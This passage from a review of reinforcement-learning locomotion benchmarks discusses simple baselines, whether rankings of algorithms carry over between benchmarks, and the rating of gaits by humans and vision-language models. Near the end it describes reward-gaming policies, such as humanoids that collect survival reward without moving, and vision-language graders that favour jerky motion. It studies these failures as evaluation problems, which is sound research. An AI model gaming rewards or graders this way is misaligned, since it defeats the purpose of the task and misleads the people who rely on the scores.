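Here *u* is the controller's action, and A and B are matrices. The aim is to keep the cost at each step, *x*ᵀQ*x* + *u*ᵀR*u*, low. The first term penalizes distance from the target and the second penalizes effort. If the designer knows A and B, the best long-run controller is linear, *u* = −K*x*, and a standard matrix equation gives K. In the learning version, the algorithm does not know A and B.

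The main advantage of LQR as a benchmark is that researchers can calculate the lowest possible cost and measure how close an algorithm comes to it. Nobody knows the highest possible score on HalfCheetah, so a score of 11,500 could be near the limit or well below it. Researchers can also easily generate new LQR problems, whereas the Gym tasks are few and fixed, which encourages researchers to tune their algorithms to those tasks.

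Recht tried several methods on two such problems. In the simpler one, the controller must push a mass along a line and bring it to rest at a target. One method fits A and B to recorded data and then calculates K as if the fit were exact. This method found a nearly optimal controller after one ten-step simulation, while a policy gradient method needed thousands of times as much data.

The harder problem is a simplified version of data center cooling. Without cooling, each of three heat sources warms by 1% per step and passes heat to its neighbors. An algorithm that slightly underestimates this growth may treat a source as cooling by itself and fail to cool it. Even the model-fitting method often produced controllers that failed to stabilize the temperatures. A version that allowed for errors in its model was much more reliable, and the methods that learned without a model did far worse than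 either. Mania and colleagues found that ARS could find nearly optimal controllers on this problem, but fitting a model required orders of magnitude less data.

LQR is a weak substitute for locomotion tasks because its dynamics follow one fixed rule, whereas the equations of a walking body change every time a foot lands. A linear controller is also optimal for LQR by construction, so the problem cannot be used to find out when a more complex policy is necessary. Recht argues in its defense that a complicated method's failure on a simple problem points to a flaw in the method. That is a good reason to use LQR as a preliminary check on learning algorithms, but success on LQR would be very weak evidence that a policy can walk.

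### Open-loop oscillators

ARS policies still respond to the state of the body. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed that as well. An open-loop controller follows a schedule that depends only on time, so it carries on in the same way whether the body is running or lying on its back. In their version, each joint *i* follows a wave:

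desired angle = *aᵢ* × sin(θ*ᵢ* + φ*ᵢ*) + *bᵢ*

*aᵢ* sets the size of the swing, *bᵢ* sets its center, and φ*ᵢ* sets how far the joint is ahead of or behind the others. The angle θ*ᵢ* advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, which lets a leg swing forward and push back at different rates. All joints share these two speeds. This leaves seven numbers to tune for Hopper, compared with 33 weights in a linear policy. Across the tasks, the oscillators had on average 7 times fewer parameters than ARS policies and 27,000 times fewer than SAC policies.

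An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES searches for good values by repeatedly testing a batch of candidates and shifting its search toward the ones with the highest returns.

The controller does use some feedback. The Gym tasks expect torques, so a simple motor controller at each joint compares the desired angle with the actual one and applies a torque to reduce the difference. Raffin and colleagues treat these motor controllers as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept position commands. Still, nothing in the system reacts to the body's height, tilt or forward speed.

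Each method trained for one million steps with ten seeds. The last column shows the oscillators with three times that budget.

| Task | Score for standing still | SAC | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0 | 240 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 4,039 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 10,538 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3,192 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
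| Ant | 1,000 | 4,514 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |

Raffin and colleagues call the oscillators' performance "respectable" and comparable to that of proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm. Their PPO results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the margin of error, possibly because of a misprint.

The survival bonus inflates some of these scores. A Hopper score of 1,241 means the body either crept forward for the whole episode or hopped faster and fell. Ant's 1,235 is little more than it would score by standing still. The oscillators are more impressive on Swimmer, where they scored highest, and on HalfCheetah, where they reached about 2.4 m/s, or 4 m/s with more training. Neither of these tasks ends an episode when the body loses its balance. The tasks did not include Humanoid, which can topple in any direction.

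The researchers then interfered with the first sensor reading in each policy's list of inputs, either adding random noise to it or replacing it with a constant value of zero or five. SAC's scores dropped rapidly. The other learned policies also got worse, though PPO and ARS declined least. The oscillators were unaffected, which their design guaranteed. They do not use that list, and in the published example code their motor controllers read the joint angles directly from the simulator.

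When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the same input, it learned to ignore that input and became far less sensitive to it. The original policy therefore depended on a signal it did not need for a high score, and its return in normal conditions did not reveal this weakness.

Feedback was an advantage in a different test, in which the researchers applied a force of 5 newtons in random directions about 50 times per episode. This reduced the oscillators' scores. The researchers acknowledge that an open-loop controller cannot recover from a fall.

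### Transfer to an elastic quadruped

Raffin and colleagues also compared SAC and the oscillators on a real, cat-sized robot with four legs, eight joints, and a spring between each motor and the part it moves. They trained both controllers in PyBullet, another physics engine, with a simulation that included the springs but not the dynamics of the motors. The reward was the distance covered in five seconds, with no added terms for smooth movement. They deliberately left out domain randomization, which varies quantities such as mass and friction during training.

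| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

On the robot, SAC kept about 5% of its simulated speed and the oscillators kept about 65%, so the oscillators were faster there even though SAC had been faster in simulation. SAC's policy sent rapidly changing commands, which made the robot move jerkily and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators are smooth by design, and they produced the fastest walking gait recorded for this robot.

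This experiment comes closer than the MuJoCo results to showing that a policy's score depended on unrealistic simulation. The simulated motors had no dynamics, which probably let the policy issue commands that real motors could not follow. But the missing motor dynamics are an omission from the robot's model rather than an error in how the engine computes contact or motion, and the engine was not MuJoCo.

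The comparison is also narrow. Ten test episodes per controller measure how much the robot's speed varies between attempts, but not between separately trained policies. Engineers also normally use the techniques this experiment excluded to make learned policies work on hardware. The experiment shows that the controller with the higher simulated score was the worse one in one realistic case, and that a suitable policy structure can partly replace randomization and reward design, but not that deep policies generally fail on robots.

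### Can a very simple controller be competent?

The 2017 and 2018 results undermine the idea that a high score requires sophisticated control, but they do not show that high-scoring policies control nothing. A linear policy that keeps Humanoid running for 15 seconds reacts to the body's state at every step. Linear feedback is a standard tool of control engineering, and Recht notes that engineers go to great lengths to build systems that respond almost linearly.

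A similar reply to the oscillator results is that steady running may need little feedback. Animals produce much of their rhythmic movement with neural circuits called central pattern generators, which inspired the oscillators. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard et al., 2024) introduces algorithms that learn a fixed sequence of actions instead of a policy that reacts to the state, and reports strong results on two high-dimensional MuJoCo tasks.

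An experiment outside locomotion suggests how to interpret such results. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), a learning system controlled the drag on an object in a physical flow. The researchers recorded its commands and replayed them without any sensor input. The replay performed about as well on average when conditions matched the original run. They caution that this does not show that feedback is useless while the policy is running.

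The Gym tasks provide such closely matched conditions by default, so a high return there is weak evidence that a policy uses feedback well. The oscillators can reasonably count as competent at walking the elastic quadruped on the kind of floor where it was tested, but not over any range of conditions that includes falls or a change of direction.

### Simple baselines on newer tasks

Researchers still use the tasks these studies found easy. *SAC Flow* (2025) describes them as a standard measure for algorithms that learn from scratch, and *CFG-Policy* (2026) reports average returns over five runs on the same five bodies.

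Researchers still use random search, though often with larger policies. Much of this work runs in Brax, a physics engine built for graphics processors, and *Beyond Speedups* (2026) lists both ARS and PPO as algorithms that work with it. *Unleashing the Potential of Differential Evolution through Individual-Level Strategy Diversity* (2026) applies evolutionary search to Swimmer and Hopper, using networks with about 1,500 parameters. For Ant and Humanoid, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses networks with three layers of 256 units. Random search is thus no longer confined to linear policies, although these choices do not show that Ant or Humanoid requires a network.

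Training tasks for real humanoids now require much more than steady forward movement. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), the robot receives a new target velocity every ten seconds, and one time in five the target is to stand still. Most of the training mixes flat and rough ground, and the hardest setting adds a push every one to three seconds. Improved versions of SAC and a related algorithm learned to follow the commands in 15 minutes, while PPO struggled with the strong pushes. An open-loop policy with a fixed rhythm could not do this task because it cannot respond to new commands. It is less clear how well a linear policy would do.

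The closest evidence comes from *RANDPOL* (Liu, Jain and Nguyen, 2025), which revives the idea behind the RBF policy for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The network's hidden layers stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the final layer. The policy had to follow changing speed and turning commands over rough ground and slopes, while friction and mass were randomized and the robot was occasionally pushed. The table compares its results with those of a PPO network whose layers were all trained, each averaged over five runs.

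| Measure | RANDPOL | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 5,225 | 377,241 |
| Average reward | 21.8 | 31.4 |
| Error in forward speed | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Error in turning rate | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The simpler method came fairly close on forward speed but was much worse at turning. Only the learned part of its network is simple. With the fixed part included, the network has more parameters than PPO's.

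Liu and colleagues then ran their policy on the real robot without further training. It walked on grass and stone, and the tests included kicks and hits from a basketball. On flat ground its forward speed differed from the command by 0.26 m/s on average, a large error given that training commands went up to 1 m/s. The reported hardware tests covered only RANDPOL, so it is unclear whether PPO, which earned a higher reward in simulation, would have controlled the robot better.

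## Whether the benchmarks test learning algorithms or the controllers they produce

A common reply to these criticisms is that the critics judge the controllers, while the benchmarks are meant to test learning algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish benchmark users, who do not need the controller itself, from an engineer who does. The engineer builds a simulator of one particular robot, checks it against the real machine and trains a controller to run on that machine.

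Spelled out, the defense goes as follows:

- A benchmark compares methods for obtaining policies, so the policies are by-products.
- Every method faces the same reward and the same physics engine, so flaws in either are fair to all.
- The ranking of methods carries over to the problems people care about.
- Therefore an odd gait does no harm.

The claim about fairness is doubtful because some methods may find a flaw in the simulator more often than others, which would affect the ranking. A defender can reply that finding the flaw is a sign of good search, and that the same search would find a good gait in a better simulator. That may be right, but it is a prediction about a different environment, so the defense depends on whether rankings stay the same from one simulator to another.

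### Rankings under new seeds and new code

A ranking of algorithms has to be reproducible on its own benchmark before it can carry over to another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). If the groups had come from two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was clearly better. Because this was a single split, it doesn't show how often such differences occur. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few, which makes the 100 seeds that Mania and colleagues later used for random search seem less excessive.

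The choice of implementation mattered as much as the random seed. With the same settings, three published implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, or roughly 1.9, 0.8 and 0.2 m/s. The implementation that was slowest on HalfCheetah scored highest on Hopper. Network size could matter even more. PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300.

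Henderson and colleagues also compared four algorithms (DDPG, ACKTR, TRPO and PPO) at their default settings, with five seeds each. DDPG learns from stored experience and explores by adding noise to its actions, while the other three are policy gradient methods.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
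| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The algorithms rank in the same order on the other three tasks, and in the reverse order on HalfCheetah. Some neighboring scores are too close to separate, but the reversal between DDPG and TRPO is well outside the margins of error. Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's poor results on Hopper to its noisy exploration, which can make an unstable body fall and end the episode. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early. The Swimmer scores are harder to interpret, because a body that curls up and flails without really swimming can earn about 130 points, and three of the four algorithms had lower average scores than that.

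Even a reproducible ranking of algorithms may reflect how they were programmed rather than the ideas behind them. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO with TRPO and found that most of PPO's gain in reward came from "code-level optimizations", which are additions that appear only in the code or that papers mention as minor details. This makes no difference to someone who just wants the better program, but a researcher using the ranking to decide which idea to build on would credit PPO's central idea with an improvement that came mostly from these additions.

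### How much depends on the design of the task

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) held the algorithm fixed and varied the environment. They used TD3, a refinement of DDPG, on versions of the Gym tasks built in the Bullet physics engine, with ten seeds per setting.

In one experiment, Walker2D policies were trained with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 and then all scored without the bonus. Training with a bonus of 1, the default, gave by far the best results. Walkers trained without a bonus tended to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step. Another experiment varied the number of time steps each command was held before the policy issued a new one. Hopper and Walker2D learned best with a new command at every time step, Ant with one every two steps, and Humanoid with one every three or four.

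Reda and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so their results show that scores depend on these choices but not whether rankings do. A change that raised every algorithm's score by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. Reda and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms may respond differently, and DDPG's reversal on HalfCheetah makes this seem likely.

### Four algorithms on Hopper

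Voelcker and colleagues tested directly whether an algorithm that does well on one benchmark also does well on another with the same kind of body and the same goal, which they regard as the minimum for a representative benchmark. They chose four algorithms whose inventors had all used the Gym tasks:

- SAC, which learns without a model of the body.
- Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, uses it to invent extra experience, and trains SAC on the mixture.
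- Aligned latent models (ALM), which learns a compressed description of the state and a model of how that description changes.
- DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), which receives no reward and tries to learn skills that are easy to tell apart.

They ran the algorithms that use a reward on three versions of Hopper: the standard Gym task, the same task without early termination, and the Control Suite's version. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra link in its torso and therefore a fourth joint to control. It also gets no reward after it falls, but the episode continues, so an untrained policy rarely gets any reward. They kept each algorithm's settings the same throughout and averaged each result over 30 seeds.

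SAC solved the Gym task but struggled on the Control Suite task, where several strong recent algorithms had reached only about 500 of a possible 1,000 points. MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on Gym but earned no reward on the Control Suite, even after some moderate tuning. DIAYN's published skills on Gym were varied movements, but on the Control Suite it learned mostly static poses, a difference visible only in pictures.

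Early termination explains only part of this. When the researchers removed it from the Gym task, MBPO did poorly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. At least one method that learns a model, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper. It uses its model to plan a few steps ahead.

The two Hoppers differ even in their sensors and joints, so one could object that they are different tasks. Voelcker and colleagues reply that such differences should not affect an algorithm this much if it is meant to be general. This seems right as a criticism of claims to generality, but it matters less to someone who wants an algorithm for tasks much like Gym's. A comparison on a single body also cannot show how common such reversals are.

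### Why MBPO lost its advantage

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks, with six seeds each. MBPO matched or beat SAC on every Gym task but consistently did worse than SAC on the Control Suite. On six of the 15 Control Suite tasks (seven by the paper's later count), MBPO never improved on a random policy. ALM showed a similar gap.

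MBPO without its model-generated experience is SAC, so that experience had to be the cause of the gap between them. The learned model's inaccuracy was only part of the problem, because MBPO still failed to beat SAC consistently on four of the six tasks the researchers tried when they replaced the model with the simulator itself. They concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

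A year later they largely closed it themselves. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model:

- The model predicts the next state and the reward together, and training reduces the combined error. On the Control Suite the reward is small relative to the state variables, so the model barely learned it and predicted rewards near zero. Since 95% of the training data came from the model, SAC learned that nothing it did was worth much.
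- The model predicts the change in the state rather than the next state itself. On the failing tasks this made its predictions much more uncertain.

The repair rescales the two kinds of prediction separately and predicts the next state directly. The repaired algorithm beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, all except two Hopper tasks, and kept MBPO's strong results on Gym. Two algorithms based on MBPO, designed to filter out or penalize unreliable invented data, also failed on a Control Suite humanoid task until they were given the same repair.

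Both sides can cite this result. MBPO's published advantage over SAC did not carry over to the other benchmark, and later algorithms inherited a flaw that had not shown up on the Gym tasks. But the idea behind MBPO carried over in most cases once its code no longer depended on the scale of Gym's rewards. Because both benchmarks use MuJoCo, the reversal is not evidence that MBPO had exploited the physics engine.

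### Agreement across larger benchmarks

In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested their algorithm MR.Q and several rivals on 118 environments: Gym locomotion, the Control Suite with joint readings and with images, and Atari games. They report "a striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks". The existing methods that did best on Gym did not repeat that success on the Control Suite, and vice versa. DreamerV3, which excelled at Atari, did worse than TD3 on Gym and failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks at all.

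*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for eight recent algorithms, averaged over ten seeds. The paper's own algorithm, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q. The paper splits HumanoidBench, a newer set of humanoid tasks, by whether the robot has hands. A Gym score of 1 equals TD3's performance, and the other columns show returns divided by 1,000.

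| Algorithm | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q with simple planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

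The rank correlation between the Gym and Control Suite columns is about 0.04, and between Gym and the two HumanoidBench columns it is about 0 and 0.33. BMPC, for example, is first on the Control Suite and seventh on Gym. These correlations are imprecise because there are only eight algorithms; a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7 would be consistent with 0.04. Seven of the eight Control Suite scores lie between 0.76 and 0.86, so small differences decide the order. As with the converged policies in the earlier worked example, a low correlation is expected when all the candidates are good. But researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between good candidates, so this explanation does not help them much.

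In a cleaner test from the same study, Chang and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 with and without its planning step. Planning raised its return on 11 of 12 Control Suite tasks and lowered it on four of five Gym tasks. Those four tasks end an episode when the body falls, while the fifth, HalfCheetah, does not. Chang and colleagues found that planning led to inflated estimates of future reward on the tasks where it lowered return. A researcher testing whether planning helps this algorithm would therefore reach opposite conclusions on the two benchmarks, and neither result would be due to chance variation between random seeds.

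Algorithm rankings also disagree outside these suites. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses 57 continuous-control datasets to compare algorithms that learn by imitating recorded behavior. The rankings agreed less between sources of data, such as human operators and trained policies, than between random groups of datasets, with groups of the same size. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that the best algorithms on Atari with plentiful training data are not necessarily the best with little.

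### Evidence that rankings do carry over

The defenders' best evidence comes from large differences between algorithms. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DQN, an early deep learning method for Atari, with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to it. Over 100 runs on each of five games, Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best, so no plausible choice of seeds would reverse the ranking.

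Large effects also seem to carry over from one benchmark to another. Fujimoto and colleagues changed one or more parts of MR.Q at a time and measured the effect on all four of their benchmarks. Five of the changes lowered the Gym score by at least 0.33, and all five also lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks. The changes that raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others had small effects on Gym. These tests compared variants of one algorithm rather than competing algorithms, but they suggest that Gym is a reasonable guide to which components matter a lot.

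Some rankings of learning algorithms hold on problems quite different from locomotion. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) applies learning algorithms to moving fluids, and SAC beat PPO at every level of difficulty. The gap narrowed in versions with several cooperating controllers, probably because PPO then had more data to learn from. PPO has also worked in team video games, drone racing and language model training, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, which makes it hard to dismiss the benchmarks that helped establish it. However, given Engstrom and colleagues' findings, what proved useful elsewhere may have been the whole program, including its minor details. One success also doesn't show how many other benchmark winners failed to prove useful elsewhere.

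New algorithms can improve on their predecessors across several suites. MRS.Q came first on three of the four benchmarks in the table. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) presents an add-on for SAC and TD3 that raised scores on multiple Gym tasks and on all four Control Suite tasks tested. In both cases the inventors ran the comparison and could refine their method until it worked on the chosen tasks. Independent tests would be more convincing, but even comparisons like these are informative, since MBPO would have failed them.

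When one method is far ahead, the evidence supports the defense that the benchmarks test learning algorithms, but it gives that defense little support when the leading methods are close. A lead of a few percent on Hopper, for example, is very weak evidence of which algorithm to use elsewhere.

### What the score measures when training and test conditions match

Even if rankings carried over perfectly, the score would be poor evidence about the controller, because researchers test each policy in the conditions it trained in. The return measures how well the algorithm optimized its objective under those conditions, and is no evidence that the controller generalizes to others. Repeating the training with new seeds does not change this, because the task stays the same.

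Reda and colleagues trained some policies from nearly identical starting poses, as in the standard tasks, and then started them from more varied ones. For comparison, they trained other policies on the varied poses from the beginning. The second column shows what share of each joint's range they drew the starting angles from.

| Task | Range of starting angles | Return if trained on that range | Return if trained on narrow starts |
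|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| Hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Ant | 100% | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The walker trained on narrow starts scored 2,459 under its usual conditions, which correctly indicated that TD3 can learn to walk. The 1,793 in the table confirms that TD3 can also learn to walk from awkward poses, but the policy that scored 2,459 could not walk from them. As in Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments, narrow starts had made the policy fragile. HalfCheetah is an exception, since its narrowly trained policy lost nothing by comparison.

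Researchers can also overfit to a benchmark by tuning their algorithms on the same few tasks for years. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for controlling buildings, warns that this may raise benchmark scores without real progress. In one of Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, switching MR.Q to a simpler way of learning rewards raised its average Gym score slightly, by 0.10, but lowered its Atari score by 0.79, so someone who tuned only on Gym might well have kept the change.

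Proposals for reform differ in how much of current practice they would keep. Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to study the benchmarks themselves, for instance by measuring how hard each task is to explore, and to explain how the chosen tasks shaped an algorithm's design. Jordan and colleagues want another kind of experiment alongside rigorous comparisons, because those comparisons take so much computing time. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, for example, estimate that one of their figures would have taken more than 100 days on a graphics processor with MBPO's original code, and they had to rewrite the code to reduce this to about four days. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) wants researchers to spend less effort on showing high performance and more on understanding how algorithms learn. He thinks even a benchmark that many consider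 saturated can serve this purpose. The diagnosis of MBPO is a good example, since it needed only familiar tasks and produced an explanation that other researchers can check.

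## Watching recordings of the learned movement

Researchers who care about a particular controller, and not only the algorithm that trained it, can watch a recording of a rollout. This takes about a minute and can reveal whether the body moves in the intended way at all. It is less clear how strong a sign of competence it is when the movement looks good.

### Movements that earn reward without doing the task

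When Mania and colleagues trained Humanoids with random search, the ones that hopped, walked backward or swirled came from seeds where training was slow. A researcher who ran three seeds, as was common at the time, instead of 100 could easily have missed these gaits. Mania and colleagues do not say how many policies learned each gait.

Pictures are even more useful when there is no return to look at, as with DIAYN, the reward-free algorithm in the Hopper study. Voelcker and colleagues drew the final states of 8 of the 20 "skills" it learned on the Control Suite's Hopper. In each case, the body had moved straight into a fixed pose. DIAYN aims to learn skills that can be told apart, and different poses are as easy to tell apart as different movements.

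A simulated body can also earn a high return without going anywhere. *PhySA* includes a comparison with Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code. After 2.6 million training steps on Humanoid, Eureka's policies had the highest average return of the four methods tested, 879 against 667 for ordinary PPO. They earned 4.73 points per step, close to the survival bonus of 5. After 10 million steps, the humanoids controlled by Eureka's policies moved their legs vigorously but finished within 3 millimetres of where they started, which anyone watching would notice in seconds.

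In a less clear-cut case, *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compares TD-MPC2, the planning algorithm from the Hopper study, with Puppeteer, which first learns to imitate 836 recordings of human movement. On a staircase task, TD-MPC2 earned the higher return because it moved forward faster, but its humanoid "rolled" up the steps. The researchers showed 46 students pairs of ten-second clips and asked which looked more natural and humanlike. Puppeteer won 86 of the 92 votes on the stairs and 449 of 460 across all five tasks.

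Since the reward was proportional to forward speed, rolling was a good solution to the task as written, and a failure only if the designers wanted the humanoid to walk. The vote is weak evidence that Puppeteer is the more robust controller, because a method trained on human movement should produce humanlike motion even if it handles pushes poorly.

### How researchers choose what to show

Many papers come with a few videos, and readers usually have to trust that the clips are typical. Studies that use panels of viewers tend to describe more exactly how they chose the clips. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), which studies simulated hands rather than legs, rendered 25 runs for each policy and task. It ranked them by a mix of success and human-likeness, and showed its 22 evaluators clips from only the top five. It used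 this procedure for every method, but a policy that moved naturally in one run out of five could look as good as one that always did.

*Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (2025) used a fairer design. For each policy, the researchers randomly chose four sets of scene settings, recorded the results from three angles and showed the recordings to 100 volunteers.

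Some researchers cannot compare methods by reward, so they ask people to rate videos of the robots. The methods in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) may each construct a different reward, so a higher training reward does not mean a better policy. Participants read the robot's instruction and rated four videos, shown in random order, from 1 to 5.

Engineers who tune real robots also watch them move. In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021), an operator watched a two-legged robot walk for about a minute with each controller setting, then said whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one and labelled it very bad, neutral or very good.

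### How far viewers' judgments can be trusted

Nobody seems to have established how many rollouts a person should watch, but probability gives a minimum for spotting rare falls. If a policy falls in 5% of rollouts, ten randomly chosen clips have only a 40% chance of including a fall (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A viewer would need 59 clips for a 95% chance, or 299 if the policy falls in 1% of rollouts. Counting falls automatically is much easier than watching that many clips.

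Viewers agree well when the difference is large, as the vote on Puppeteer shows. For subtler judgments, the closest evidence comes from AI-generated videos of moving objects. In *MotionInsight* (2026), three annotators scored each video for physical plausibility and two similar qualities. Their agreement averaged 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The annotators had received training and studied reference examples, so casual viewers of robot videos would probably agree less.

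It is harder to tell whether viewers' ratings predict anything physical. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people to compare videos of a simulated robot dog whose controller either moved the spine in one of four ways or kept it rigid. The rigid spine used the least energy but ranked third of five for naturalness. Across the four ways of moving the spine, the rank correlation between naturalness and energy efficiency works out to 0 for walking, 0.8 for trotting and 1 for turning. With only four items to rank, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

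Viewers rated a spine pattern based on measurements of real dogs the least natural, though Hafner and colleagues had expected it to look the most natural. The researchers suspect this was because the robot and the dogs differed in size and weight. Viewers also had nothing in the scene to show how big the robot was.

*Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence from hardware. An algorithm proposed two gaits at a time for a real two-legged robot on a treadmill, and an operator chose the better one. The researchers limited each choice to two because operators had trouble remembering the details of more. The operator favored an efficient gait without measuring efficiency. After 30 rounds, the researchers calculated a mechanical cost of transport, which is the energy used per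 unit of weight and distance, of 0.26 for the gait that the algorithm estimated the operator liked most and 0.74 for the one it estimated the operator liked least.

This does not show that appearance predicts robustness, though. The operator also disturbed the robot, varied the treadmill speed and listened for harsh noises, and appearance was the last of five criteria. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people's ratings of simulated rollouts predict robustness or success on a real robot.

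### What a recording cannot show

Ordinary video misses some of what a policy does. A Hopper policy issues 125 commands per second, so a video at 30 frames per second shows the body after roughly every fourth command. The policy could reverse its torques with every command, and the video might show only a slight tremble. A viewer can see a foot slide across the floor, but cannot see it sink a millimetre into the floor in a shot of the whole body. A viewer also cannot tell whether the forces behind a movement are realistic.

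Brief spikes in torque are just as hard to see, and so is the motors' overall effort. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) compared versions of a Unitree G1 controller that differed in one design choice at a time. In simulation, every version completed all 1,024 test motions without falling. Some choices mainly changed how hard the motors worked, not how closely the robot followed the motion, so a viewer might see little difference between those versions.

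Other problems appear only on the robot. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes policies that began to shake when moved from simulation to a real robot. The researchers suspect that stiff joint controllers amplify small errors in the simulator's model. The shaking decreased when the policy issued commands less often. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that real motor electronics often filter commands and cap current and voltage, and that general simulators leave out these lowest-level controllers. A simulated video therefore cannot show how a gait would look with those controllers in place.

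### Vision-language models as viewers

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, AI models that process both images and text, to watch the recordings. *TEXEDO* (2026) has two models score each humanoid clip under each of two sets of instructions, first from 8 still frames and then from 16, and averages the eight scores. These scores cannot reflect anything that happens between the frames. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked three methods in the same order as 20 human evaluators. But the videos were AI-generated, so their faults included melting limbs, which are probably easier to spot than a jerky gait.

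*PhySA* asked four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of GPT-4o) to rate how good the movement looked in about 100 clips of Gym's Humanoid. All four tended to give higher ratings to movement with greater joint acceleration, a measure of jerkiness. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.66. The researchers think the models mistake large, energetic limb movements for confident walking, but they did not test this explanation.

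The correlation may overstate how much jerkiness itself raised the models' marks. The clips came from two training methods, one of which produced jerkier movement on average, so any other visible difference between the two gaits could have influenced the marks. In a separate test, the researchers trained policies to keep the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, with no penalty for jerkiness. These policies had about five to six times the joint acceleration of the PhySA policy, yet their average marks were 4.8 to 5.0, compared with 4.9 for PhySA. The models' marks for individual clips also barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.008), although their rankings of the training conditions were fairly similar.

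The researchers then used the marks in training. PhySA is a PPO setup with two additions to the reward. For the first, GPT-4o marks a 12-frame clip from 0 to 10 after every 200,000 training steps. The system keeps a running average of the marks and converts it into a bonus:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest mark

bonus per step = 0.5 × (average ÷ 10 − 0.5)

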